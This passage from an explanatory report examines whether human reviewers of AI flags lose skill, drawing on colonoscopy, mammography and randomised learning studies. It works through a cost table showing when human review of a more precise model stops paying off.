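| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced ones gained well over a year of practice between the first and the last, which could have hidden some loss.

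Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. However, a three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also measured unaided work while AI was in use in other rooms, and found no decline in the 2,356 examinations done without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI, and the others stayed about the same, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The Japanese study wasn't randomised either, and three years of experience could have offset a loss. A lasting loss of skill is possible, but the colonoscopy studies don't establish it.

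### Randomised experiments on skill

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of short-term harm, though in tasks less similar to reviewing flags. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These people solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant. The rules for excluding participants had probably removed more weak performers from the group without the assistant. In a replication that fixed this, the gap was smaller (71% against 77%) but still significant.

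How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the replication, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the loss. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a school trial that assigned the kind of help at random. Students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower in a later exam than those without AI, but students with a tutor designed to make them work through problems did no worse. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using an AI also performed close to a group without one.

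Accepting a flag without examining the case resembles asking for the answer. Reviewers might keep more of their skill if they regularly judge some cases before seeing the flags, which would also provide current estimates of their unaided performance. None of these experiments tested this with professional reviewers, and none compared high-recall with high-precision settings. The main evidence that the setting itself can matter is still that the face annotators did worse after losing a restrained assistant.

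### When the model leaves people less to do

A better model changes the reviewer's job. With the old version of Transpara, about one in 1,100 examinations scoring below 10 contained a cancer that radiologists had detected at screening, compared with about one in 2,200 with the new version. A radiologist reading only those examinations would have about half as many cancers to find in almost the same number of images, and people tend to search less well when positives are rare.

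Using AI can also shift people's work from routine mammograms to disputed ones. Kelly and colleagues used past data to simulate replacing the second of two human readers with Google's AI. The number of ordinary human readings fell by 46%, but the number of readings needed to settle disagreements rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Overall reading time fell by 32%. The simulated process found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. The simulation didn't test how well real panels would judge the AI's flags.

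At some point, review can start to do more harm than good. Suppose there are 10,000 cases and, as before, a missed positive loses 100 minutes, a false alarm that gets past review loses 20 and each check takes two. Reviewers see only the flagged cases and wrongly dismiss 5% of the correct flags. They reject 80% of the old model's false alarms but only 60% of the new model's, because the remaining ones are harder to spot, as the face recognition reviewers found at strict thresholds.

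| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 97 |
| False alarms | 210 | 13 |
| Minutes saved by rejecting false alarms | 3,360 | 156 |
| Minutes lost by dismissing correct flags | 450 | 485 |
| Minutes spent checking | 600 | 220 |
| Net effect of review | 2,310 saved | 549 lost |

The reviewers are nearly as careful as before, but the new model leaves them few errors to correct, and they have almost as many chances as before to introduce errors of their own. The developer could lower the threshold to catch more positives, send reviewers only the least certain flags, or end human review. In the fact-checking study, a newer model reduced the estimated benefit of any human help to a fraction of a percentage point.

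If an organisation stops routine review, it also loses the human decisions that would reveal a fall in precision. It should keep labelling random samples of both flagged and unflagged cases, and decide in advance what error rate would bring reviewers back. It also needs people who can still review cases. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several of their routine tasks.
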